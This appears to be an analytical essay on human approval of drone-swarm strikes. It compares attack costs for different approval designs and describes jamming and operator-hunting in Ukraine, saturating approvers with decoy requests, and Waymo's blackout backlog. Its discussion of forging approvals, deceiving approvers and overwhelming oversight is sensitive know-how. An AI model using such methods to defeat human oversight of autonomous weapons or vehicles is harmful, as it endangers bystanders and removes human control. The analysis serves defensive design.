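The figures for a shared credential are probably too high, because software can repeat a forged command with almost no extra effort. For an attacker who has that credential, 200 drones may cost little more to attack than one. The cost of using false evidence also depends on whether one deception covers the whole fleet. At *q* = 0.5, deceiving the approver separately for each of 200 drones would cost 2,400, compared with 12 for deceiving them once for the whole fleet.

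Approval per unit therefore looks much safer, but it does not help against an attacker who needs only one drone, for example to bomb a crowd. That attack is equally difficult whether the swarm has five drones or 500. Someone who has to answer 200 requests may also be more likely to approve a false one, which raises *q* for every request.

The minimum cost of an attack also doesn't show how much damage the attacker can do. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) proposes calculating the most damage an attacker can do with each possible budget, including damage from attacks that never reach their final goal. If one approval covers the fleet, an attacker who relies on forgery can misuse every drone with a budget of 25 and none with less. If each drone needs a separate approval and credential, misusing each additional drone costs another 25. An owner who cannot rule out a successful attack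 may care more about this difference than about the cost of misusing the first drone.

Published threat models give little reason to think that larger swarms are harder to attack. According to *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, a single compromised drone can disrupt an entire swarm that lacks strong authentication. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that navigation errors in one compromised drone can spread to others as they coordinate. It also describes compromised drones that behave normally while they join the swarm and sabotage it later. Neither attack requires the adversary to compromise every drone.

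Sanders (2017) writes in *Drone Swarms*, a US Army monograph, that a swarm can lose a few drones and still overwhelm a defence, but that a hacker who puts a virus in its software might hijack the whole swarm and turn it on its owner. Having many drones helps when an attacker has to deal with each one separately, but not much when they share software, keys or a picture of their surroundings.

Swarm size does seem to protect against some kinds of interference. Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020), in *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, simulated drones that form a ring around a target. Each drone keeps a set distance from the target and moves away from its nearest neighbour. The drones do not communicate and cannot tell whether a neighbour is friendly. Hostile drones joined the ring and herded the others aside to open a gap. Two hostile drones opened an average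 of 23.5 per cent of the ring when it had eight defenders, but only 6.5 per cent when it had 64. Eight hostile drones against 64 defenders opened only 7.8 per cent.

The protection grew more slowly than the group, since multiplying the defenders by eight shrank the gap by a factor of less than four. It also depended heavily on the movement rules. When the defenders gave avoiding neighbours twice the weight of keeping their distance from the target, the attackers never opened a gap. The simulation included no human approval, so it shows how a larger group dilutes interference, but not how hard it is to obtain a false approval.

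### When the attacker only wants to stop the swarm

An attacker who wants to stop the swarm needs a separate attack tree. Suppose the swarm has 20 drones and disabling each one costs 1 unit. Without an approval gate, stopping the whole swarm costs 20. If there is a gate and it fails closed, the attacker can stop the swarm by blocking the radio link that carries approvals, which costs 5.

If the gate fails open instead, blocking the link no longer stops the swarm. But an attacker who wants to misuse the swarm could block the link at a cost of 5, then feed the software false evidence at a cost of 6, without convincing anyone. The table compares the designs at *q* = 0.5.

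| Design | Cheapest way to misuse the swarm | Cheapest way to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6 | 20 |
| Enforced gate, fails closed | 12 | 5 |
| Enforced gate, fails open | 11 | 20 |

A gate that fails closed doubles the cost of misuse but cuts the cost of denial to a quarter. A gate that fails open avoids that drop in the cost of denial, but it limits how much a good approver can raise the cost of misuse. If the approver improved enough to catch three in four false requests, misuse would cost 24 with the closed design but only 11 with the open one.

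The trade-off gets worse as the swarm grows. Disabling 200 drones one by one would cost 200, but blocking a single approval link would still cost 5. A large swarm is hard to stop mainly because it can keep operating after losing members, and requiring approval over a single link removes much of that advantage.

These figures exaggerate the harm if the swarm already depends on a radio link for other reasons. *From Static to Adaptive Defense* (2025) models attackers who jam individual drones, the links between them, or the link from the ground station to the lead drone. The attackers choose targets at random, stick to one, or pick whichever will cause the most disruption. If the whole swarm stops when its leader loses contact, an attacker can already stop it easily by jamming the leader's link, so an approval sent over that link adds no new weakness. The paper assumes that the ground station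 is trustworthy, so it does not cover attacks on the approver.

Other protections that fail closed have the same drawback. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, the researchers held the clock of a vehicle's independent veto at zero. The veto could no longer check whether its sensor data was fresh, so it blocked every command in all ten runs, even though the sensors were working normally. The paper calls this an attack on availability, not on safety. The earlier design paper, *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, proposes a radio tone whose loss makes a drone land or shut down. This would stop a drone that had escaped its owner's control, but an enemy who could block the tone might bring down healthy drones.

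### What real attackers charge

No one appears to have published a field measurement of what it costs to attack a swarm with an approval gate, or of how much the gate adds. The closest evidence on price concerns email accounts. For *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers and asked 27 criminal services to break into Gmail accounts that the researchers had set up. Only five made a real attempt. The accounts used two-factor sign-in, which requires both a password and a code sent to the owner's phone. The researchers report that attackers doubled their prices when they discovered this, though the increases varied. One service advertised $123 and eventually charged $383, while another went only from $92 to $100.

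This fits the idea that an extra required step makes an attack harder, but it also shows why the added difficulty may be smaller than the designer hopes. The successful attackers who needed the code sent the victim to a fake Google page that asked for the password and then the code, so one deception got them past both steps. They did not break into the phone network. In Google's records of real victims of these services, attackers tried each account a median of seven times before they got in or gave up.

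*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) studied something closer to human authorisation, a phone prompt that asks the account owner to confirm a sign-in by pressing "Yes". These prompts blocked 90 per cent of targeted attacks, compared with 76 per cent for codes sent by text message. If each try had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the expected cost of a successful attack would be ten times the cost of one try. That estimate is too high for attackers who change their approach after a failure, like some of those in *Hack for Hire*. An account owner also knows whether they have just tried to sign in, whereas a swarm's approver has to judge a distant scene from sensor data that the attacker may have falsified.

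Across the different kinds of challenge, the same login checks stopped 52 per cent of legitimate users from signing in, although 97 per cent got into their accounts within a short time. Google does not let someone who fails a strong challenge switch to a weaker one, which denies attackers an easy way in but can lock owners out until they get back to a familiar device or network. A lockout is usually a nuisance for an email user, but in the Guarded Swarms simulation the supervisor had an average of about 18.5 seconds to approve an interception, so one failed sign-in could have been enough to let the intruder through.

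## Blocking the approval: jammed links and attacks on operators

An enemy can cause the same failure on purpose, by jamming the radio link that carries the approval or by attacking the person who gives it. The swarm's designers therefore have to decide what each drone does when no answer comes.

### What a drone does when nobody answers

A drone that cannot reach its approver can abort, wait, return, or continue under a pre-authorisation. The first three options fail closed, since no strike follows. Continuing fails open with respect to the missing approval, although someone approved a broader class of strikes earlier.

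A drone aborts by landing or destroying itself on the spot. Aborting suits the enemy best, because every drone that flies into the jamming is lost. If the drones land intact, the enemy can also collect them and search them for keys.

Waiting lets the mission resume when the link comes back, but it uses up the battery. A drone that can fly for 30 minutes and has a target ten minutes from base can wait for ten minutes if it has to fly home afterwards, or for 20 if it is a one-way weapon. An enemy who can jam the link for that long stops the strike. Circling in one place also makes the drone easier to shoot down. Waiting works better when the link drops briefly, such as when a hill blocks the signal.

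Returning saves the drone for another attempt. But it may lead an observer to the launch site, and the enemy can turn back the next flight by leaving the jammer on. Leaving it on carries some risk for the enemy, because a powerful transmitter reveals its position.

If the drones are set to continue when they lose their link, jamming prevents a recall instead of a strike. This rule fails open, so an enemy who wants the swarm to hit the wrong target may even welcome it.

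Jamming rarely affects every drone in a swarm equally. A drone with a working link could relay an approval to the others, provided the approval is for a target rather than a particular drone. But if each drone relies only on its own link, some may turn for home while the rest attack with fewer aircraft than the approver expected.

### What jamming has done in Ukraine

Figures for losses to jamming are poor. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks* repeats a claim from the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV ("first-person view") drones failed to reach their targets around Bakhmut. These are small aircraft that a pilot flies into the target by watching live video. The figure comes from a Russian counter-drone unit, which had an obvious interest in a high number, and the article also attributes failures to distance and terrain.

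GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* is much less pessimistic about Ukraine's small drones. It concludes that interference with control links has not disabled the fleet, because the Ukrainians keep adapting their equipment to exploit gaps in the jamming. It also says Russian units are far better at jamming links with noise than at systematically sending false signals. If so, an enemy in this war is more likely to block an approval than to forge one.

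According to the same eyewitness account, video remains the most vulnerable link. An approval is a tiny message that a transmitter can repeat until it gets through, but live video needs a wide, steady channel. Jamming may therefore cut off an approver's video while still letting them reply. A still picture needs less capacity, though it shows only one moment.

Both armies have responded by replacing the radio with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unrolls kilometres of fibre as it flies, and radio noise does not affect the signals inside. The fibre would carry an approval just as well as a steering command. *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit* (Kulish, 2026) describes how Russia used such drones to cut Ukraine's main supply route into the Kursk region, and reports that one flew over central Kharkiv on 1 December 2026.

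Controlling drones by cable has drawbacks. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, reports that adding a cable to one Russian drone reduces its range and warhead size, though it can still hit targets up to 20 kilometres away. The institute also cites a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv, which observed that Russian units there still relied largely on radio because they lacked trained operators. Cables would also be awkward for a swarm, since twenty drones weaving around each other could easily tangle or cut them.

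The other response is terminal guidance. The operator chooses a target on the screen, and software locks on to it and steers the drone for the last stretch of the flight, even if the link fails. Russia began using this on its Lancet-3 attack drone in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The institute adds that these drones cannot tell targets apart and still rely on people for that. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise reports that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own.

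Approving a target can require very little connection time. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes intercepted video from a Ukrainian drone that lost its signal several times during the flight. At 56 seconds the display showed that the drone was awaiting confirmation of a target, and by 62 seconds it had locked on. If the pilot gave that confirmation, the link had to work for only a few seconds, and later jamming could not have blocked the approval.

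### How approval moves earlier

Terminal guidance keeps the human decision but moves it a few seconds earlier, and other systems move it earlier still. In an interceptor system that Ukraine has tested against Shahed attack drones, the operator selects a target and authorises the engagement, and the software does the rest, according to Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions*. The 95 per cent is the share of the process that is automated, not the share of Shaheds destroyed.

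In a Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, the last human decision came before take-off. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays the findings of a *New York Times* investigation. Operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and its software was to pick the final target during the approach. Investigators believe the software had learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building, exploded nearby and killed three civilians.

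According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, the drone had no antenna for contacting an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, so they were probably not coordinating as a swarm. Ukraine had no control link to jam, and the Russian operators could not call off the attack. This account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts, and the newspaper's photographs show parts from other drones, not the one that killed the three people.

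A drone has to carry any instructions given before launch, so the enemy may recover them from the wreckage. This drone's small onboard computer was unencrypted, and the investigators could read its terrain images and the code that listed the kinds of target it would attack. Someone who knows what the software looks for can more easily deceive the next drone.

### The test near Bakhmut

The best-known case of drones attacking people without a final human decision is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, probably in mid-2024. It became public through Matthew Sparkes's article in *New Scientist* on 10 June 2026. The account of the test came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) lists the article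 because one of the institute's professors commented on the news.

dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* gives most of the technical details. The Ukrainian military launched ten quadcopters, which had instructions to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode". In this mode an AI model searched the area for targets and attacked whatever it found. Kokhanovskyy said that the operators had no connection to the drones and could see no video, as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports. Piloted drones went to look at the area later, and the people who studied the results concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

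Later accounts make this sound firmer than it is. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the manufacturer "confirmed" two deaths, while dev.ua writes of several soldiers. Both accounts come from the same remark by the same man, so they do not corroborate each other. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) was more cautious, noting that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to check.

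It is well documented that a senior industry figure described the test in public at an event hosted by his own government's embassy, which makes an outright invention less likely. But the accounts do not identify the military unit, the exact date or the dead soldiers, and nobody has published a recording of the attack. Even the people who ran the test inferred the result from what the piloted drones showed afterwards. Bodies and a wrecked truck in an area under constant fire do not prove which weapon hit them, and the reported result does not show how many of the ten drones found a target.

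Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules, and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. He blames existing restrictions for the lack of progress since the test. An academic who spoke to *New Scientist* concluded instead that the test must have shown drones to be more effective with people in the loop. The project stopped after one trial, which is consistent with either explanation.

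Sources describe the rule differently. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on AI in the final stage of an interception, which would seem to forbid the terminal guidance that Ukrainian drones openly use. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous targeting of people, which is easier to reconcile with practice. Meduza cites a statement by former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov that Ukraine has since continued tests in Crimea of AI that selects targets independently.

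Several writers call the ten drones a swarm, but none of their accounts mentions the drones coordinating with each other. Someone still chose the area and ordered the launch, but no one could withdraw this area approval once the drones were in flight. If a Ukrainian patrol had entered the area during the flight, or a Russian soldier had tried to surrender, no one could have told the drones to stop.

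### Hunting the people who approve

An enemy can block an approval by attacking the operators as well as by jamming the link. Russia's defence ministry set up a drone organisation called Rubicon in August 2024, and its combat units typically target drone teams and supply lines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) estimates that the organisation grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. A standard detachment now has 474 posts, and its counter-drone group includes two radar teams, two electronic warfare teams and two teams that search for radio signals.

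RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops* explains that these signals help Rubicon find drones and the people who fly them. An approver who transmits from the front therefore reveals their position each time they answer. prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Rubicon can detect operators up to ten kilometres from the front.

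The most widely repeated figure about these attacks is that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. It comes from Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who told RFE/RL what the brigade had reported. The RFE/RL article names neither the brigade nor the week, and "losing" could include the wounded as well as the dead. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* and other outlets repeat the figure without adding evidence. It is best read as one unit's worst week rather than a typical rate of loss.

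If a unit with one pilot per drone loses seven of its ten pilots in such a week, it can still fly three drones. But if one person approves strikes for a swarm of twenty drones, losing that person stops all twenty from striking.

Deputies help only a little at this rate of loss. If each approver had a 70 per cent chance of being out of action by the end of the week, independently of the others, a swarm with two approvers would have nobody left 49 per cent of the time. Reducing that to below 5 per cent would take nine approvers. In practice, approvers who share a shelter or an antenna would probably be lost together. Each additional approver also gives an attacker another person to bribe and another credential to steal.

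Operators who survive an attack may do the job less well, because they have to work longer shifts to cover for those killed or driven off. The Swedish Defence University's *Open seminar* (2026) summarises research by Matveieva and Navumau, who interviewed twelve Ukrainian drone operators in active combat. They found that the whole system degrades when operators are exhausted and becomes reliable again once the operators rotate and recover.

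Ukraine hunts Russian operators in return. In October 2026 the Ukrainian general Andrii Biletskyi said his corps had used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found (Zoria, 2026, *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*). The following month Ukraine said it had hit four Russian drone control posts in one day, one of them Rubicon's (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*).

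### Moving the approver away from the front

In July 2025, Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, responded to the threat from Rubicon with a plan to let operators fly battlefield drones from any city in the country. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* reports that he saw remote control as the next step and autonomy as a later one. The Cipher Brief describes armed Ukrainian ground robots that held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025 while their operators stayed somewhere safe.

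Operators are safer farther from the front, but the distance they need keeps changing. According to Dowling, in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*, drones now make movement deadly up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact. In November 2026 Ukraine struck a Rubicon base in occupied Berdiansk, about 106 kilometres behind the front. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Ukraine Hits the COMMAND Network Behind Russia's Drone Attacks*, report that the Ukrainian General Staff listed a ground control station among the targets, though the full extent of the damage is unverified.

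A remote approver also depends on a longer chain of connections. The answer might travel from an office to a data centre, then to a relay near the front, then by radio to the drone. If a chain has four connections that each work 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works about 81 per cent of the time. The enemy can still jam the final radio link, and also has more equipment to hack or bomb. However, the operators are safer, and an antenna is easier to replace than a trained operator.

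The delay on a longer link is less of a problem for approving an attack than for flying the drone. A one-second delay may cause a pilot to miss the target, but it hardly matters to someone who takes ten seconds to decide. An armed force could therefore keep approvers far from the front and leave the steering to software on the drone, as long as the approvers still receive a recent picture of the target.

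### Dropping the approval or moving it

Some people who have followed this contest conclude that approval for each strike will not survive, because a drone that needs an answer is useless if the enemy can cut every link. By June 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, expected the next step to be cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them, dev.ua reports. Small Wars Journal supports keeping people in the decision but warns that commanders may come to see removing them as a practical necessity.

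But the enemy in Ukraine cannot cut every link. Fibre-optic drones stay connected to their operators until impact, and drones with terminal guidance need a connection only until the operator chooses a target. Ukraine's own jamming is limited too, and Kulish quotes a Ukrainian air defence officer who admits that his side cannot yet reliably jam the new frequencies of the drones attacking Kharkiv. The argument is more convincing for long flights beyond the reach of cables and reliable radio, especially against moving targets.

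The Cipher Brief article reaches the other conclusion, that armed forces should decide where human judgment matters most instead of promising that someone will approve every shot. It recommends keeping human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and letting supervised software handle urgent defence, such as shooting down incoming drones. For each type of mission, it calls for a short written statement of where people fit in the process and the drawbacks of that choice.

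Moving an approval earlier gives bystanders more time to move between the last human decision and the strike. The table shows how far one could travel in that time, on foot at 1.5 metres per second or in a car at 50 kilometres per hour.

| Last human decision before the strike | Distance on foot | Distance by car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 metres | 140 metres |
| 1 minute | 90 metres | 830 metres |
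| 10 minutes | 900 metres | 8.3 kilometres |
| 1 hour | 5.4 kilometres | 50 kilometres |

The drones in the Bakhmut test reportedly flew for ten minutes before they began to search, which matches the ten-minute row. The planners would have needed an empty margin of 900 metres around the area to be sure that nobody could walk into it during the flight. This may be possible near a front line that civilians have left, but not around a petrol station in a city.

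Bounding the approval means attaching limits that the drone can enforce without radio contact: a boundary on the map, a time after which it must not attack, a kind of target and a maximum number of strikes. Jamming the control link does not remove these limits, although an enemy who spoofs satellite navigation might mislead a drone about where the boundary lies. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that, even with these limits, once a drone loses contact the only human decisions left are those made before launch, by people who chose a category of target without seeing the actual one. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a set destination and a category of target, and it still killed three civilians.

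The limits also need to stay the same, or become stricter, when the link fails. If a swarm needs approval for each target while it has contact but may attack anything in its area once contact is lost, the enemy can widen the swarm's permission by jamming the link. A safer rule would let a drone without contact finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, but not choose a new one. Jamming could still prevent attacks, but it could not authorise new ones. The Lieber Institute article notes that electronic warfare is pushing both sides towards software that works without a link, so more drones will be able to attack after losing contact.

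## How many requests one person can judge

An attacker who can neither cut the link nor reach the approver can still try to keep the approver too busy to answer. This tactic, called saturation, creates more requests or targets than the defender can handle in the time available. It requires no stolen key, and the requests can be genuine, since a real attack with enough targets has the same effect.

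### Fan-out

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can run the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, meaning how long it can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. While the operator deals with one unit the others work alone, so

units per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

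If a drone can work for ten minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, one person can run 10 / 0.5 + 1 = 21 drones. Doubling the time between requests or halving the time to answer each one raises this to 41.

The result applies only to the task and equipment that produced the two times. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, link the number of robots a person can manage to the robots' autonomy and the interface's design. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for all tasks.

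The formula also assumes that each request arrives just as the operator finishes the previous one, so it gives a maximum. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective below their full capacity.

Using fan-out to plan security is even riskier, because the enemy can change the neglect time. A drone that requests approval every ten minutes in a quiet exercise may request it every minute once the enemy fills its path with decoys.

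### Approvals as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with requests that arrive unevenly. Suppose 40 drones each ask for approval every ten minutes on average, or four requests a minute in total, and each review takes 30 seconds on average. Each minute's requests then take two minutes to review. By the fan-out formula, two people are enough, since they could run 42 drones between them. But they would have to work without a pause, so they would have no spare time to catch up after several requests arrived close together.

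Three people would be busy two-thirds of the time. The standard model assumes that requests arrive independently at random, that review times vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), and that the next free approver takes the oldest request. If *a* is the work that arrives each minute, here 2 person-minutes, the chance *C* that a new request finds all three approvers busy is

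*C* = *B* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *B*), where *B* = (*a*³/6) / (1 − *a*/3).

With *a* = 2, *B* is 4 and *C* is 4/9. Three approvers can answer six requests a minute, two more than arrive. The mean wait is *C* divided by this spare capacity, which gives 0.22 minutes, or about 13 seconds.

More than half of the requests don't wait, but about one in six waits longer than 30 seconds for review. Even this comfortable arrangement would be too slow for the Guarded Swarms simulation, where the supervisor had about 18.5 seconds to answer. About 69 per cent of answers would come too late, mainly because many reviews take longer than that even without a wait.

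The wait rises steeply as the approvers run out of spare time.

| Requests per minute | Share of time that three approvers are busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 42 seconds |
| 5.5 | 92% | 1 minute 42 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 8 | 100% | Grows without limit, with two more requests waiting every minute |

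Suppose the enemy scatters decoys that double the requests to eight a minute. A decoy adds to the workload even if the approver rejects the request it triggers. Handling the requests now takes four people working without breaks, and a fifth to keep the average wait down to about 17 seconds. With three people, the backlog grows by two requests a minute. After ten minutes, 20 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than three minutes. If the decoys then stop triggering requests, the approvers need another ten minutes to clear the backlog.

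The enemy can use up all the spare capacity by adding two requests a minute, which is less than double the existing number. Another two a minute will occupy each approver the defender adds.

In practice, the backlog would eventually stop growing. If each drone waits for an answer before sending another request, 40 drones can never have more than 40 requests open. Requests also expire, which shortens the queue, but the swarm loses those targets. The three approvers could keep up by cutting each review to 20 seconds and answering nine requests a minute, but they would risk making more mistakes.

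### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on one person running a large swarm dates from November 2021, when DARPA held the last field exercise of its OFFSET programme at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for urban training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. A commander in a virtual reality headset sent small drones and ground robots to search the town, find a valuable target and secure it. In one two-hour shift the commander deployed, though not all at once, 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

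The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. They write in their abstract that the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently". The estimates crossed it on eight of the twelve shifts with data, but usually briefly. Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 per cent, counted as overload, and the longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

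However, averages over long shifts hide the busiest periods, which an attacker would try to create. For 35 minutes on the day DARPA's guests came to watch, the team launched as many vehicles as it could and kept them moving. The share of estimates that indicated overload rose to 16 per cent during that time.

The longest overload came when the team had launched only two drones, as a test. The mobile network kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue orders through a system that needed repeated restarts. On another occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," the commander recalled. The number of robots is therefore a poor guide to the workload. An enemy may delay approvals and add to the approver's work just by degrading the radio link.

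Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The commanders' ratings of their workload were generally lower than the estimates. The commanders also had help from people who watched for safety hazards and changed batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by the other team in the programme, divides the human work into five roles. In that team, the commander planned the mission and a separate operator handled the swarm.

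Supervising tactics is also a different job from judging individual strikes. The OFFSET commander gave orders such as "survey this building", and software chose the vehicles and planned their routes. One signal could release a whole phase of the mission. Fourteen orders in about a minute was a very high rate. If each order sends out ten drones, a person can direct a hundred drones with ten decisions, but judging a hundred proposed strikes on separate targets would take a hundred decisions.

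The targets in the exercise were also easy to identify. DARPA had put up printed tags, similar to QR codes, and the software looked up whether each one stood for an enemy, a civilian or a bomb, so nobody had to decide from a blurred picture whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition could raise the workload, and that even a few live video feeds would raise it. The team had tried live video outdoors in earlier exercises and found it little use, because the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. The experiment therefore supports broad approvals for large swarms, but provides little evidence on whether one person could judge each strike.

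### When the number of drones suddenly changes

Workload may also depend on what the operator was doing just before. Hunt and colleagues tested this with 34 people recruited online. Each participant watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

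In the first study, 16 people watched clips showing between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change. Compared with when the number had not changed, people rated the workload the same or lower after an increase, and the same or higher after a decrease. The researchers suggest that a gradual increase helps people adjust, while some of the earlier strain remains after a decrease.

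The second study showed 18 people between 8 and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. Accuracy fell in every comparison when the number rose by eight, and improved when it dropped by eight. The differences in reported workload shrank as the changes got larger. Several participants described big jumps as surprising or panic-inducing.

The researchers call the results of the first study modest, and spotting a missing dot is very different from approving a strike. They also point out that software could do most of this monitoring. The finding about large jumps is still relevant to saturation because, although the researchers advise designers to increase swarm size in small steps, an attacker has every reason to make all the extra requests arrive at once.

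### The San Francisco blackout

This happened by accident to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

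Waymo later told California's regulator that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. In more than 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout zone between noon and 11 pm, so there were about two long stops per car on average. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

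Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the mobile network had failed and cut the cars off from their helpers, whereas Waymo's managers blamed the surge in requests when they testified in March 2026. Most of the cars eventually drove on, which could have happened because answers arrived late or because the network recovered.

Nobody outside the company can reconstruct the queue of requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does give staffing figures for a later date, February 2026, when about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 800 cars in this one neighbourhood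 each asked a question within the same ten minutes, and each answer took 30 seconds, their requests would occupy 40 people for those ten minutes, more than half of the worldwide shift.

A ratio of one to 43 can work well on an ordinary day because cars get into difficulty at different times and for different reasons. The 13-second wait calculated earlier also assumes that requests arrive independently. In the blackout, a single cause triggered requests from hundreds of cars at once. Anyone who can create a common cause, for example by sending the same confusing signal to every unit in a swarm, can overwhelm the approvers with much less effort than by triggering each request separately.

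The order in which people answer requests also matters. Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that handling requests in a poor order could compound delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the assistants might have had to free particular cars first. A first-come, first-served queue gives no priority to a car that blocks ten others.

Waymo describes the assistants' answers as advice that a car may reject, so they were not authorisations in the strict sense. But a car that stops until it gets an answer behaves much like one with a gate that fails closed. Waiting may do little harm when a drone is over open water, but a car that waits in a junction blocks traffic, and here the delay spread to the emergency services. City officials rang Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. Those calls might have helped to clear the jam, but one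 official spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked during smaller power cuts. After the blackout, it chose to reduce the number of checks. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to ask a person for confirmation. Waymo also told the city that it had set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first and had given its hotline staff more training.

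The message to the fleet works like a pre-authorisation, since one human decision replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. It removes a bottleneck that more staff would only have eased. But it creates a more valuable target for an attacker, because one false outage message could make every car that receives it less cautious at dark signals. Waymo has not reported any such attack.

Stalled Waymo vehicles again contributed to gridlock in the crowds at the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

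### Seventy-one detections an hour

The same problem arises in military targeting with Ukraine's Avengers system, which searches video from drones and fixed cameras for enemy vehicles and equipment. It makes 12,000 detections a week, according to *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, a 2024 statement from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The system does not fire, and people still check the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. The Cipher Brief article raises the question of when this checking becomes nominal, because exhausted staff cannot properly reassess what the software recommends.

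Twelve thousand detections a week is about 71 an hour, day and night. If 30 seconds were enough for each, the work would take 36 minutes of every hour, so one person on duty could just about do it. If a proper check took five minutes, it would take six people on duty around the clock, without breaks. Detections probably also come in bursts, when the weather clears or an assault begins, and then even six people would fall behind. To judge whether the checking is real, we would also need to know how long each check takes, how many people share the work and how many detections become proposed strikes.

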